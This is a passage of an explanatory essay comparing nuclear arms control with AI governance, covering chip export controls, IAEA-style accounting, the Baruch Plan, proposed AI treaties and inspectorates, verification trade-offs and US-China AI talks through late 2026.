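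Governments were more hesitant to attack larger opponents. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that Bertrand Russell, who later organised the Russell-Einstein Manifesto, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. The United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It attacked neither country, even though the Soviet Union had no bomb until 1949 and China had none until 1964. Hendrycks and colleagues use these episodes to show that fear of a rising rival can make leaders contemplate extreme measures, but the episodes also show that leaders can decide against them.

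China and the United States both have nuclear weapons now, so an attack would be more dangerous than in any of these cases. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either going to war over an activity that looked harmless. But they note that during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States risked nuclear war rather than let the Soviet Union keep missiles in Cuba. They think a government would be most likely to take such a risk again if it could see that its rival's AI was undergoing an intelligence explosion.

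## Scarce ingredients: uranium and computer chips

A government that fears a rival's AI project could try to cut off the rival's chip supply, which is less dangerous than attacking its data centres. Nuclear policy has restricted access to bomb material for decades. Many people know roughly how a fission bomb works, but few states can make the material. Hendrycks and colleagues, who proposed deterrence by sabotage, also want governments to treat advanced AI chips "like we treat enriched uranium". Chips share some of the features that make uranium controllable, but the models trained on them do not.

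### Why bomb material is scarce

Natural uranium cannot fuel a bomb. Only 0.711% of it is uranium-235, the form a uranium bomb needs, according to DFAT, Australia's foreign ministry. Nearly all the rest is the slightly heavier uranium-238. Separating the two, a process called enrichment, is difficult and expensive because their chemical and physical properties are very similar. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics* calls enrichment the main barrier to making uranium for weapons. A typical power reactor uses fuel with 3.5% to 5% uranium-235. Uranium with 20% or more counts as highly enriched, and skilled people could make a weapon from it, but weapons-grade uranium usually has at least 90%.

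A country that enriches uranium for its own reactors has already done about five-sixths of the separation needed to reach weapons grade. Out of 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about seven are uranium-235. To reach the 4% used in reactor fuel, a plant has to remove about 825 of the other atoms, leaving seven in 175. To reach weapons grade, about 90%, it has to remove only about 167 more. Klyman and Piliero note that the United States pursues nuclear energy agreements with nearly 50 countries, under which the partners receive fuel and promise not to enrich uranium themselves.

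Plutonium is the other bomb material. Reactors produce it as they run, but a state has to extract it from the spent fuel in a reprocessing plant, which is also hard to build and hard to hide.

### How inspectors account for it

To decide how much missing nuclear material should worry inspectors, the IAEA uses a "significant quantity", roughly the amount that might be enough to make a bomb. It also estimates how long a state would need to turn each kind of material into metal parts for a weapon.

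| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make metal parts |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from pure compounds |
| Highly enriched uranium (20% or more uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from pure compounds |
| Uranium below 20%, including natural uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

The quantities differ from a critical mass because they allow for waste in manufacturing. The times are based on the assumption that the state already has the necessary plants and has tested the other parts of its bomb. Plutonium or highly enriched uranium still inside spent fuel would take one to three months to convert. Inspectors use the quantities to determine how small a loss they have to detect and the times to determine how often to look.

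Inspectors check the material through a kind of bookkeeping. Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 200 kg and ships out 190 kg. It should have 510 kg left. If inspectors find 507 kg, the missing 3 kg may be stuck in the pipes, the scales may be slightly wrong, or someone may have taken it. A state might also remove 700 grams a month, which would exceed a significant quantity within a year. The agency's list of ways to hide a diversion includes falsifying records, replacing real fuel with dummy fuel and borrowing material from another plant during an inspection. Inspectors use seals, surveillance and laboratory samples to detect these methods.

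Some specialists think the limits are too generous. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* repeats a proposal to cut the quantities for plutonium and highly enriched uranium by a factor of about eight, to roughly 1 kg and 3 kg. If the lower figures are right, a state could take enough for several bombs before the loss reached the current limit. Both the current and the proposed limits are amounts that inspectors can weigh.

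### From chips to copies

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest case for treating chips like uranium. It compares the steps from ore to enriched uranium with the steps from raw materials to chips and from chips to a trained model. Each process is long, difficult and expensive, and governments could monitor it.

Chips are physical objects, so a seller can count them, give them serial numbers and refuse to supply them. Very few companies can make the best ones. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) dominates production and depends on machines from one Dutch company, ASML, while Nvidia dominates design. Sastry and colleagues point out that between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each of the dual-use goods that the main nuclear exporters have agreed to control. Some steps in making an AI chip depend on a single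 company, so chips may be easier to control than nuclear equipment at the manufacturing stage.

Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips in a data centre that uses a lot of power. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) illustrates this with a photograph of a 960-megawatt data centre campus next to the nuclear power station that supplies it, and argues that outsiders can detect and monitor both. The number of operations in a training run is also measurable, but an inspector can't use it to determine what the model will be able to do, whereas the enrichment level of uranium is a good indicator of its likely use.

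A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, would fill one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Sending the file over a gigabit internet connection would take a little over two hours. The developer can keep the file from others only by guarding it, and an inventory would not reveal that someone had copied it, because the original would still be there.

Running a model takes far less compute than training it, so after training, a shortage of chips mainly limits how many copies someone can run at once. A developer that has published the weights cannot take them back or control who copies them.

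The product therefore becomes harder to control as it becomes more dangerous, the reverse of the nuclear case. Ten tonnes of natural uranium yield only a few dozen kilograms of bomb material, which guards can lock in one room.

### The limits that Sastry and colleagues concede

Sastry and colleagues admit several weaknesses in the comparison. Chips are not radioactive, so port detectors and inspectors cannot identify them by their radiation, as they can uranium and plutonium. Nuclear controls also took decades of political struggle to build, usually in response to crises, and still did not stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons.

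They also note that a chip does the processing, which makes it more like a centrifuge, the spinning machine that enriches uranium, than like the uranium itself. A data centre is then more like an enrichment plant. Every kilogram of uranium in a secret bomb is missing from somewhere else, so inspectors could notice the loss by accounting for uranium. But the chips used to train a model stay in their racks, ready to train something else, and an inspector who counts them will find none missing.

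Counting chips can still show how much a developer could do. Nuclear analysts make a similar calculation with centrifuges when they estimate a state's "breakout time", the least time it would need to enrich enough uranium for one weapon. The AI equivalent would be the time a developer needs to train a model with some dangerous ability on the chips it has.

Sastry and colleagues find no obvious nuclear parallel for the release of weights. Countries with published information about bomb design have often been unable to build a bomb because they lacked the material. Someone who downloads a model's weights has the finished model, and needs only moderate expertise to use it without the chips that trained it. That person may still need a laboratory or other equipment to do harm, but controls on chips would no longer be an obstacle. Sastry and colleagues therefore want strong protection for weights,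 and rules in place before dangerous models become widely available.

### How many chips a dangerous model would need

A worked example shows how long a limit on chips might last. Suppose a model with some worrying ability takes 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, about 25 times as much as GPT-4, and the training run lasts 90 days. Each chip can do 10¹⁵ operations per second but in practice achieves 40% of that, or 4 × 10¹⁴. In 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, one chip can do about 3.1 × 10²¹ operations, so the run would need about 160,000 chips.

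Developers also learn to get the same ability from less compute. If software efficiency triples every year, the same model will need one-ninth as much compute after two years, or about 18,000 chips. Cunningham and colleagues considered estimates ranging from 2.5-fold to tenfold a year. The table also gives the cost of the run, assuming a chip costs $2 an hour.

| When the run takes place | Chips for a 90-day run | Cost of the run |
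|---|---|---|
| Now | 160,000 | $690 million |
| Two years later, if efficiency grows 2.5 times a year | 26,000 | $110 million |
| Two years later, if efficiency grows 3 times a year | 18,000 | $77 million |
| Two years later, if efficiency grows 10 times a year | 1,600 | $7 million |

The example assumes that the chips run without breaking down and do not get faster. Faster chips would reduce the numbers further. It also assumes that the efficiency gains apply fully to a model of this size, and it leaves out the experiments that come before the main run. A developer starting from nothing would therefore need more than the table shows, but one that could copy published methods would avoid much of that experimentation.

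A developer could also use fewer chips for longer. With threefold growth, 4,500 chips could do the later run in 360 days. An inspector would have to watch for small clusters running for long periods as well as large ones.

A "significant quantity" of chips would thus go out of date quickly. The dispute over the significant quantity of plutonium concerns a factor of eight. If software efficiency tripled every year, the number of chips needed would fall by that factor in less than two years. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit, and each reduction would subject more companies and universities to it.

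Efficiency helps the leaders too. A company that still had 160,000 chips after two years could train a much more capable model than the original. Chip controls could therefore keep a rival behind the frontier for as long as the shortage lasted, but they could only delay the rival in reaching any fixed level of ability. Sastry and colleagues accept this, suggesting that controls may affect when an ability spreads but not whether it does, and that society would have to use the delay to prepare.

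### The general-purpose objection

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, American security scholars, reject the comparison with uranium in their 2025 article for AI Frontiers. They argue that AI is a general-purpose technology, like electricity, with uses across the economy. Nuclear fission has one overwhelmingly important strategic use, the bomb, and nuclear power supplies less than 10% of the world's energy. AI may make it easier to build terrible weapons, but so does having more people with physics doctorates, and governments do not regulate doctorates like weapons.

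Horowitz and Kahn describe the nuclear control system as an export cartel, which lets some countries buy nuclear materials for energy and refuses to sell to those that want weapons. A cartel works only if its members control something that others cannot get without them, and they think AI has no such ingredient. Smugglers have reportedly taken large numbers of Nvidia chips into China despite export controls. Chinese companies may in time learn to make equivalent chips, and the controls give them a stronger reason to try. Better algorithms can also partly replace hardware.

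Klyman and Piliero accept that AI depends on scarce chips, and they estimate that the United States and China control more than two-thirds of the world's compute. They think governments could limit who builds the most advanced models, but could hardly stop a model from spreading once someone has built it. In September 2024, they wrote that people could freely download many models just one generation behind the best.

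Chipmaking is concentrated, which is a good reply to the claim that no part of AI can be kept from others. Enriched uranium is scarce mainly because enrichment is difficult, not because there is little ore, and advanced chips are scarce for a similar reason. Horowitz and Kahn may be right that the chip shortage is temporary, but they accept that export controls can gain time. A barrier that lasts ten years is still useful, and even the nuclear barrier is imperfect, since nine states have overcome it.

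Another reply is that many firms use AI or adapt existing models, but few can afford the largest training runs. Sastry and colleagues calculated in 2024 that if spending trends continued, training a leading model in 2032 would cost about 2.2% of American GDP, similar to a year of the Apollo programme. They doubted that anyone would spend so much without enormous returns. They also want controls to exempt small-scale computing, so that the rules would not affect most of the economy, including hospitals that use AI to read scans.

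These replies work better for some dangers than for others. Chips may be a useful point of control if the fear is that one country will reach superintelligence first, because that race depends on the most advanced models. But if the fear is that a terrorist will get help with a virus, the best model matters little once a slightly older one can give that help. A criminal who can wait one generation may get that older model free. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that some specialised models with dangerous abilities also need little compute. Horowitz and Kahn add that states will have less reason to stockpile chips if such models are good enough for most military work.

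Withholding highly enriched uranium does little economic damage because few people need it, but a country without chips could miss much of the benefit of AI. "Chips for Peace", a 2024 proposal by Cullen O'Keefe that Hatz describes, tries to address this problem. Participating states would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits broadly and together deny chips to states outside the agreement. Hatz notes that such plans risk dividing the world into privileged and excluded states, a familiar complaint about the nuclear system.

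### Selling chips to China

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but in December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell China the H200, a powerful chip though not its best. In January 2026 the Commerce Department stopped refusing export applications by default and began reviewing each one. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* lists the conditions: shipments to China could not exceed half the number sold to American customers for domestic use, an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, and the government would collect a 25% tariff.

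Amodei attacked the decision at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 20 January. "It's a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea," he said, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026). eWeek's *Davos 2026* (2026) reports that he went on to imagine the seller boasting that Boeing had made the casings. Semafor's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that he also said the United States was "many years ahead of China" in making chips. To explain the stakes, he asked people to imagine 100 million people smarter than any Nobel Prize winner, all under one country's control.

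The comparison exaggerates what a buyer gets from a sale of chips. A warhead is a finished weapon, whereas even 160,000 chips only let the buyer train a model, which might translate documents or help design a virus. Selling centrifuges would be a closer parallel. North Korea also probably wouldn't turn down a warhead, whereas Beijing has restricted imports of the H200 to encourage Chinese companies to use domestic processors.

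Amodei's argument is stronger without the comparison to warheads. If chips limit China's progress and the leader in AI will gain decisive power, selling chips to China gives away an advantage that the seller cannot recover. Both conditions are open to dispute. On the same day in Davos, the head of Google DeepMind said that Chinese AI was only months behind, according to Bloomberg's *Tech Chiefs at Davos Highlight AI’s Power as a Geopolitical Tool* (2026). Such a small gap after more than three years of export controls could mean that the chip shortage had made little difference, or that China would have caught up without it.

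Amodei had a commercial interest, since a shortage of chips in China would hold back Anthropic's competitors. But he was also criticising Nvidia, which had announced two months earlier that it and Microsoft planned to invest up to $15 billion in Anthropic.

The opinion site Brussels Report replied directly to Amodei, calling past experience with such restrictions "not exactly reassuring". Others defended the sales without mentioning him. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, said controlled sales would strengthen American technology. Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, had argued that keeping American chipmakers out of China could help their Chinese competitors. Beijing's restrictions weaken Huang's argument, because they suggest China intends to develop its own chips whether or not the Americans sell theirs.

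### Where the chips went

By 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of 879,868 chips to companies with Chinese ties, out of more than 3.4 million that Nvidia and its competitor AMD had asked to sell, according to the Associated Press article *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). If the approved chips performed like the ones in the worked example, they could carry out five of the 90-day runs at once.

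Far fewer reached China. AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reports that Kessler told Congress on 14 July that exports of the H200 had been "minimal" so far. Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to Chinese customers in the quarter that ended on 25 October, but said in November that it had stopped shipping them. Financial Express, citing Reuters, reports that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter mainland China, and that several big internet companies had recently obtained about 10,000 each. 10,000 chips alone would take nearly four years to finish the run in the example.

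The government also found it hard to know who was buying. Cybernews' *Nvidia H200 chips approved for Chinese firms linked to sanctioned entities* reports that one approved company, New Matrix, gave an address near Beijing where the *New York Times* found an empty building. Analysts suspected the company was a front for firms linked to a restricted investor. An inspector who visits a declared uranium plant can at least check whether the plant and its uranium are there.

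People can also use chips without importing them. A Chinese company can rent computing time in Singapore and receive the trained model over the internet, but a country that pays a foreign plant to enrich uranium still has to bring the uranium home. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued an interim rule to restrict such remote access. CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* reports that exporters will need licences to send advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand. The rule takes effect after 90 days, in mid-February 2027, according to Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026).

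The rule followed a scandal over Huang's relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) recount in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Megaspeed was already facing allegations that it had helped provide restricted chips to China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November that no further restrictions were necessary, but many in Congress disagreed.

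Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that by early December congressional leaders had agreed to add three chip bills to the annual defence bill, but Congress had not yet passed them. Together, the AI Overwatch Act, the Match Act and the Chip Security Act would restrict sales to China of chips and the machines that make them, and require a way to tell which country an exported chip is in. The controls on machines target the narrowest point in the supply chain, though the machine maker ASML still expected about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from China.

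The Chip Security Act comes closest to nuclear accounting. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, examined the version a House committee passed in March. That version would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism on exported chips. The department could choose the method, such as software that checks a chip's location or "periodic on-site audits". Rehman, who says she has no legal experience, objects that a company expecting an audit could move its chips before the auditors arrived. The IAEA's measures include random inspections at short notice, which make that kind of evasion harder.

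## International control and inspection

The Chip Security Act would let the American government track chips sold abroad, but it would not let anyone check what American companies do with theirs. An international system would have to check both. Less than a year after Hiroshima, the United States proposed a far-reaching system of this kind for nuclear technology.

### The Baruch Plan

Early in 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, asked a panel of advisers how the world might control atomic energy. David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government power company, chaired the panel, and Oppenheimer was its most influential scientist. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report, published in March, rejected the idea of banning the bomb and relying on inspectors to enforce the ban. Making fuel for a power station and making it for a bomb involve much the same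 work, so inspectors would have to guess what a government intended.

The panel wanted an international Atomic Development Authority to control the world's uranium and run every plant capable of making bomb material. Countries could still do research and use small amounts of material for medicine. Because only the authority could lawfully run an enrichment plant, any national plant that an inspector found would be a violation, whatever its purpose. The authority would also spread its plants among several countries. If a government seized the plants on its territory, other countries would know at once and have time to respond before it had a bomb.

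President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations. Baruch kept much of it but thought it lacked a means of punishment, so he insisted on swift penalties for violators that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would give up its bombs only once the system was working.

The Soviet Union had reasons to object beyond its wish to ban the weapons first. It would have had to open its mines and factories to foreigners while only the Americans had the bomb. Most members of the new authority would probably have sided with Washington, and without a veto the Soviet Union could not have blocked penalties against itself. At the end of December 1946, the UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote had little effect because the Soviet Union could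 still veto the plan in the Security Council. Stalin was also building his own bomb by then and might have refused even a more generous offer.

Zaidi and Dafoe studied the years from 1944 to 1951 for lessons about powerful technologies. They found that a radical plan for international control can win broad support when people fear a technology enough, but that this support may be weak or cynical. A government risks little by backing a plan it expects its rival to reject. They also found that secrecy can do harm, that technical experts need political skill to have much influence, and that governments tend to muddle through such problems without a grand strategy.

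The closest AI counterpart to the Acheson-Lilienthal scheme is the Multinational AGI Consortium, which Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed in 2023. Only the consortium could develop the most advanced AI. Its member states would enforce a ban on all other attempts but would not restrict narrower AI. The proposal shares the earlier scheme's main advantage, because an inspector who found a very large training run outside the consortium would not have to work out its purpose to know that it broke the ban.

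The three did not address whether governments would accept such a ban. The 1946 dispute suggests where governments might disagree. If American companies kept their chips and models until the consortium was running, China would be in the Soviet Union's position in 1946. If the companies handed them over first, the United States would give up its lead on trust. The transfer would also be more complicated than in 1946, when one government owned all the bombs, because companies in at least two rival countries would have to give up their most valuable property.

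### An inspectorate for AI

The IAEA has a narrower role than the agency Baruch proposed. It leaves mines and enrichment plants with states and companies, and checks that states without nuclear weapons are not diverting civil nuclear material to weapons. In *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, published by the London think tank Chatham House, Afina and Lewis (2023) call this work extraordinarily successful, except in Iraq in the late 1980s. They say the agency found several other violations and helped to reverse most of them, but not North Korea's.

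Iraq pursued a secret weapons programme while inspectors visited its declared sites. After the Gulf War of 1991 exposed the programme, the agency drew up rules that give inspectors wider access, including to some undeclared sites, but each state chooses whether to accept them. The agency cannot punish violations itself. Its board can report them to the Security Council, whose permanent members still have the veto that Baruch wanted to remove.

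A week before the 2023 statement appeared, Altman and two other OpenAI founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, wrote that the world would probably need something like an IAEA for superintelligence. For projects above a certain level of capability or of resources such as compute, the agency could inspect systems, require audits, test whether they met safety standards, and restrict how widely developers released them. The founders wanted it to concentrate on existential risk and leave other questions, such as what an AI may say, to each country. They suggested that companies start by voluntarily following some of the agency's future rules.

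António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, supported the idea of an agency the following month, but pointed out that only member states could create one. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has also suggested the IAEA as a guide, according to AI Frontiers. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) reports that Altman has also suggested a national body modelled on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees American nuclear power stations. A national body would be easier to create because it would not need China's agreement, but it could do nothing about a dangerous project there.

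Afina and Lewis object that the IAEA's methods would not work on AI. Routine inspections can expose secret nuclear work because bomb materials leave distinctive traces, but AI is mostly software, which leaves none. They recommend staged releases, audits and risk assessments, following the US Food and Drug Administration's approach. As models for an international body, they prefer the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change or the International Telecommunication Union, whose members regularly revise the rules for radio frequencies.

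Afina and Lewis's objection is strong against an agency that tried to track copies of models, but weaker against the OpenAI proposal, which would inspect the few projects with enough chips to train a frontier model. They acknowledge that training can require supercomputers. Governments have so far moved closer to their alternative. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI, which assesses evidence but does not carry out inspections.

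An AI agency with the IAEA's inspection rights would also have too little access to the countries that matter most for AI. The five recognised nuclear powers do not have to open their weapons programmes to the IAEA, and they decide which of their civil sites it may visit. The five include the United States and China, where companies train most frontier models. An AI agency would therefore need greater rights over the strongest states than the IAEA has ever had. Altman and his colleagues were asking for something closer to the arms control treaties between Washington and Moscow, which let each side inspect the other.

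### A treaty about who may have chips

The Non-Proliferation Treaty is unequal because it recognises only the states that tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 as nuclear powers. The other members give up the bomb and accept IAEA inspections, but keep the right to civil nuclear technology. A member can leave with three months' notice.

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has proposed a similar treaty for AI that would control access to advanced chips. An international agency would check whether each country regulated frontier AI adequately, and countries that failed could not import the chips. Supporters argue that this plan would avoid the permanent elite that critics say the nuclear treaty created, because any country could qualify for chips by passing and enforcing the right laws, whereas no country can now become a recognised nuclear power.

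The agency would mainly inspect governments, checking whether each had a national regulator that did its job, so it would need fewer inspectors than a body that examined every model. But a national regulator might be lenient with its own country's leading company, and the agency would have to detect this. The United States would also have to pass inspection, although it could hardly be denied the best chips, since its own companies design them. In their podcast on the nuclear comparison, LaRoche and Panda argue that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than designing international frameworks. Belfield's treaty cannot work until the main AI powers govern AI at home.

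A state that had already bought the chips it needed would be tempted to leave the chip treaty. North Korea acquired nuclear technology while it was a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. A country that left the chip treaty would keep its chips but lose access to newer ones and to spare parts. That penalty would be serious for a state that planned to compete for a decade, but small for one that expected to build a superintelligence within a year.

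### How well the nuclear system worked

*The Trouble With the Nuclear-AI Analogy*, a *Foreign Affairs* essay available in translation from Minval, challenges the assumption, shared by all these proposals, that the nuclear system succeeded. In 1963 President Kennedy predicted that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons within a decade. Only nine have them today, but the essay gives international institutions limited credit for this.

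South Korea and Taiwan gave up early weapons programmes after the United States threatened to withdraw military support and offered them protection and access to markets. Libya yielded to long American and British pressure. Sweden and Switzerland decided that a bomb would cost too much. Argentina and Brazil abandoned their programmes after becoming democracies and turning their foreign policies towards regional cooperation. As apartheid was ending, South Africa dismantled the six warheads it had built. The essay also credits Israeli air strikes with destroying the programmes of Iraq and Syria, but Iraq's secret programme, which the IAEA missed, continued for another decade after Israel bombed its reactor in 1981.

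The system could do little to stop a government that was determined to have the bomb and could withstand the pressure. India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea all acquired it. Even among the recognised nuclear powers, China and France did not join the Non-Proliferation Treaty until 1992.

The treaty did better among its own members than this list suggests. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, so North Korea is the only country that joined, left and then built a bomb. The effects of pressure and institutions are also hard to separate. When Washington threatened an ally over a secret programme, it could cite a promise the ally had made, and inspectors could later check whether the ally had stopped. The essay's evidence therefore shows that the treaty worked, but mainly on governments that a superpower could pressure or that did not want the bomb badly enough to make the sacrifices it required.

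No outside power can offer the United States or China protection or threaten to withdraw it, and both countries want advanced AI. The nuclear record is more encouraging about countries further behind, which might accept limits on AI in exchange for chips or access to other countries' models.

Pressure on a country to disarm can also fade. In *Why a North Korea-U.S. summit is cause for concern*, Choi, a South Korean newspaper editor writing in December 2026, notes that Trump now calls North Korea a nuclear power and that its disarmament is no longer on the diplomatic agenda. Choi fears a deal that would limit the missiles able to reach America but leave in place the warheads aimed at South Korea.

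The absence of nuclear war since 1945 is weaker evidence of good governance than it seems, although the usual explanation credits arms control, hotlines and careful deterrence. The essay emphasises how close the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 came to war. American officials planned an invasion of Cuba without knowing how many Soviet nuclear weapons were there. A Soviet submarine nearly fired a nuclear torpedo at American ships. When an American spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace, the fighters sent to escort it home carried nuclear weapons.

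The world may have avoided nuclear war partly through luck. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1% every year, the world would still have had a 44% chance of getting through 81 years without one. At 2% a year, that chance would have been about 19%. The peaceful record is therefore consistent with either a very safe system or one that carried a serious risk and happened to survive. People who want to copy the system for AI would need to know which it was.

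The essay argues that governments need a system designed for AI, even though no disaster like Hiroshima has yet frightened the public into supporting one.

### Three inspections or seven

Rival states would need to verify any limit on AI they adopted, and the nuclear test-ban talks of 1963 show how difficult that can be even when both sides want an agreement. Daley (2026) recalls in *Proving the Negative* that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had offered three on-site inspections a year, while the United States asked for seven. Instruments could detect tremors from far away but could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. Inspectors had to visit the site to be sure, and they could also be spies.

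Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 tremors a year could be earthquakes or secret nuclear tests. Inspectors visit a random sample of them, and a visit always shows which it was. The table shows the chance that they catch at least one test.

| Secret tests among the 50 tremors | With three inspections | With seven inspections |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 14% |
| 5 | 28% | 55% |
| 10 | 50% | 81% |

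Real inspectors would do better, because they would visit the most suspicious places first. Still, under either proposal, a state could probably hide a single test but would run a real risk of being caught if it needed a long series. Seismologists could not say which number was right, and Daley describes each as a political judgement about how much uncertainty a government should accept.

The two sides never agreed on the number of inspections, and they also disagreed about inspection procedures and the wording of the treaty. The treaty they signed that summer banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but left out underground tests, the only kind that required intrusive inspections. Both superpowers went on testing underground for decades. An AI treaty could make a similar compromise by limiting training in very large data centres, which satellites can see, and ignoring smaller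 or scattered ones. Developers would then have a reason to move training to the data centres it did not cover.

The superpowers later accepted much more inspection than seven visits. Under a 1987 treaty that eliminated a class of missiles, each side could inspect the other's bases at short notice and station monitors permanently outside one of the other's missile factories. Under later treaties, inspectors counted the warheads on a missile while a cover hid their design. The Soviet Union had the same reasons to fear spies in 1987 as in 1963, but its leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, wanted an agreement much more than his predecessors had.

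This history supports the optimistic case in Mauricio Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023). Baker compared several kinds of nuclear agreement and considered AI that needs thousands of specialised chips to train. He concluded that, with enough preparation, checking compliance with an AI treaty would pose no worse problems than nuclear inspectors had managed.

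Baker had substantial preparation in mind. Engineers would need affordable, secure ways to check how chips had been used without exposing private data. Governments would need to set up a basic inspection system early, even with gaps, so that they could close the gaps quickly once they had the political will. Baker's conclusion depends on chips remaining necessary, so it would not apply to a dangerous model that someone could train on a small cluster or download.

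### What inspectors might learn

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explain in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) why states often refuse inspections that would benefit both sides. A state needs to see enough to know that its rival is keeping the agreement, but what it sees may also help it attack the rival. Arms control is possible only if some level of access would reveal cheating without making either side insecure.

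Suppose, using made-up units, that an agreement is worth 10 to each state and that every inspection exposes secrets worth 1. If the two sides need seven inspections a year to trust each other, each still gains 3. If they need twelve, each would lose 2, and they will not sign even though both want the limits. The covers on the warheads helped by reducing what each visit exposed. Engineers hope to do the same for AI with chips that can give cryptographic proof of how they have been used without disclosing how the developer trained its model.

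Daley argues that solving one of these problems can make another worse. He imagines an agreement under which the United States and China would declare every training run above a certain size. National laws would require laboratories, cloud companies and the operators of large clusters to keep records that nobody could secretly alter. A joint office would compare those records with lists of chips and could ask to visit a site if the two did not match. The two countries would agree in advance on what counted as a serious violation and on its consequences.

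The agreement's purpose would be to give each side warning of what the other was doing, so that neither had to assume the worst. It would not stop anyone from training a model, but even this limited aim would require help from other countries that host chips.

Detailed records would make it hard to hide a training run, but they could reveal how a company trains its models. If the office received only totals, the company's methods would be safer, but a state might pass off one large run as several small ones. Better AI tools would help the office spot this cheating. They would also let a rival infer more from every record, so each side would want to hand over less. Politicians who opposed the agreement could cite the remaining doubt to demand more access, which would expose more secrets.

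In the earlier example, suppose better tools reduced the inspections needed from seven to four but tripled what each one gave away. The total loss would rise from 7 units to 12, which is more than the agreement is worth. If the tools only doubled what each inspection gave away, the total loss would be 8 units and the agreement would survive. Daley claims only that the worse outcome could happen. Baker could reply that privacy-preserving chips would limit what each inspection gives away, though nobody has yet tested such chips between two hostile governments.

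A more basic difficulty is that the side that is ahead may not want to give any warning. Daley thinks the exchange makes sense only if neither side expects a short lead to become permanent. Some nuclear treaties depended on each side being able to destroy the other, and he sees no equivalent in a race that one side might win for good. He therefore thinks AI negotiators can borrow methods from arms control, but not its strategic basis.

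Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, reject limits altogether. They point out that AI could greatly increase a state's power, which is why the United States and China invest so heavily in it. The prospect of that power explains why a state confident of staying ahead would refuse a treaty, but it also gives a state unsure of its lead a good reason to want one.

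### The talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have so far discussed warnings and principles but have not agreed on limits or inspections. The retired American general Shanahan (2025) recounts in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that AI must never replace human judgement in launching nuclear weapons. That promise would be very hard to check from outside, but neither side had much reason to break it.

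American and Chinese teams discussed AI again during trade talks in September 2026, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). A few days later, Trump and Xi met in Washington and agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, they also agreed to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The Chinese foreign ministry still called the dialogue the "China-US AI Dialogue". Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported that the dialogue was due to meet by November.

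Before leaving for the next summit, in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the American aims were for the two countries to share good ways of testing advanced models before release and to keep people in charge of decisions. According to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, he also wanted to prevent misunderstandings and warned against illusions about how far the two countries differed.

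The United States and China continued to compete while they prepared to talk. On 15 November the United States and nine other countries, including Japan, South Korea, Britain and India, signed the San Francisco Declaration, a promise to keep sensitive AI technology from hostile states. According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Seoul joins U.S.-led AI pact*, the declaration is widely seen as an attempt to build a bloc without China. The next day the Commerce Department issued its rule on remote access to chips, which two Chinese ministries opposed. These measures look more like the start of an export cartel than of an inspectorate, and the cartel would exclude China, among other countries.

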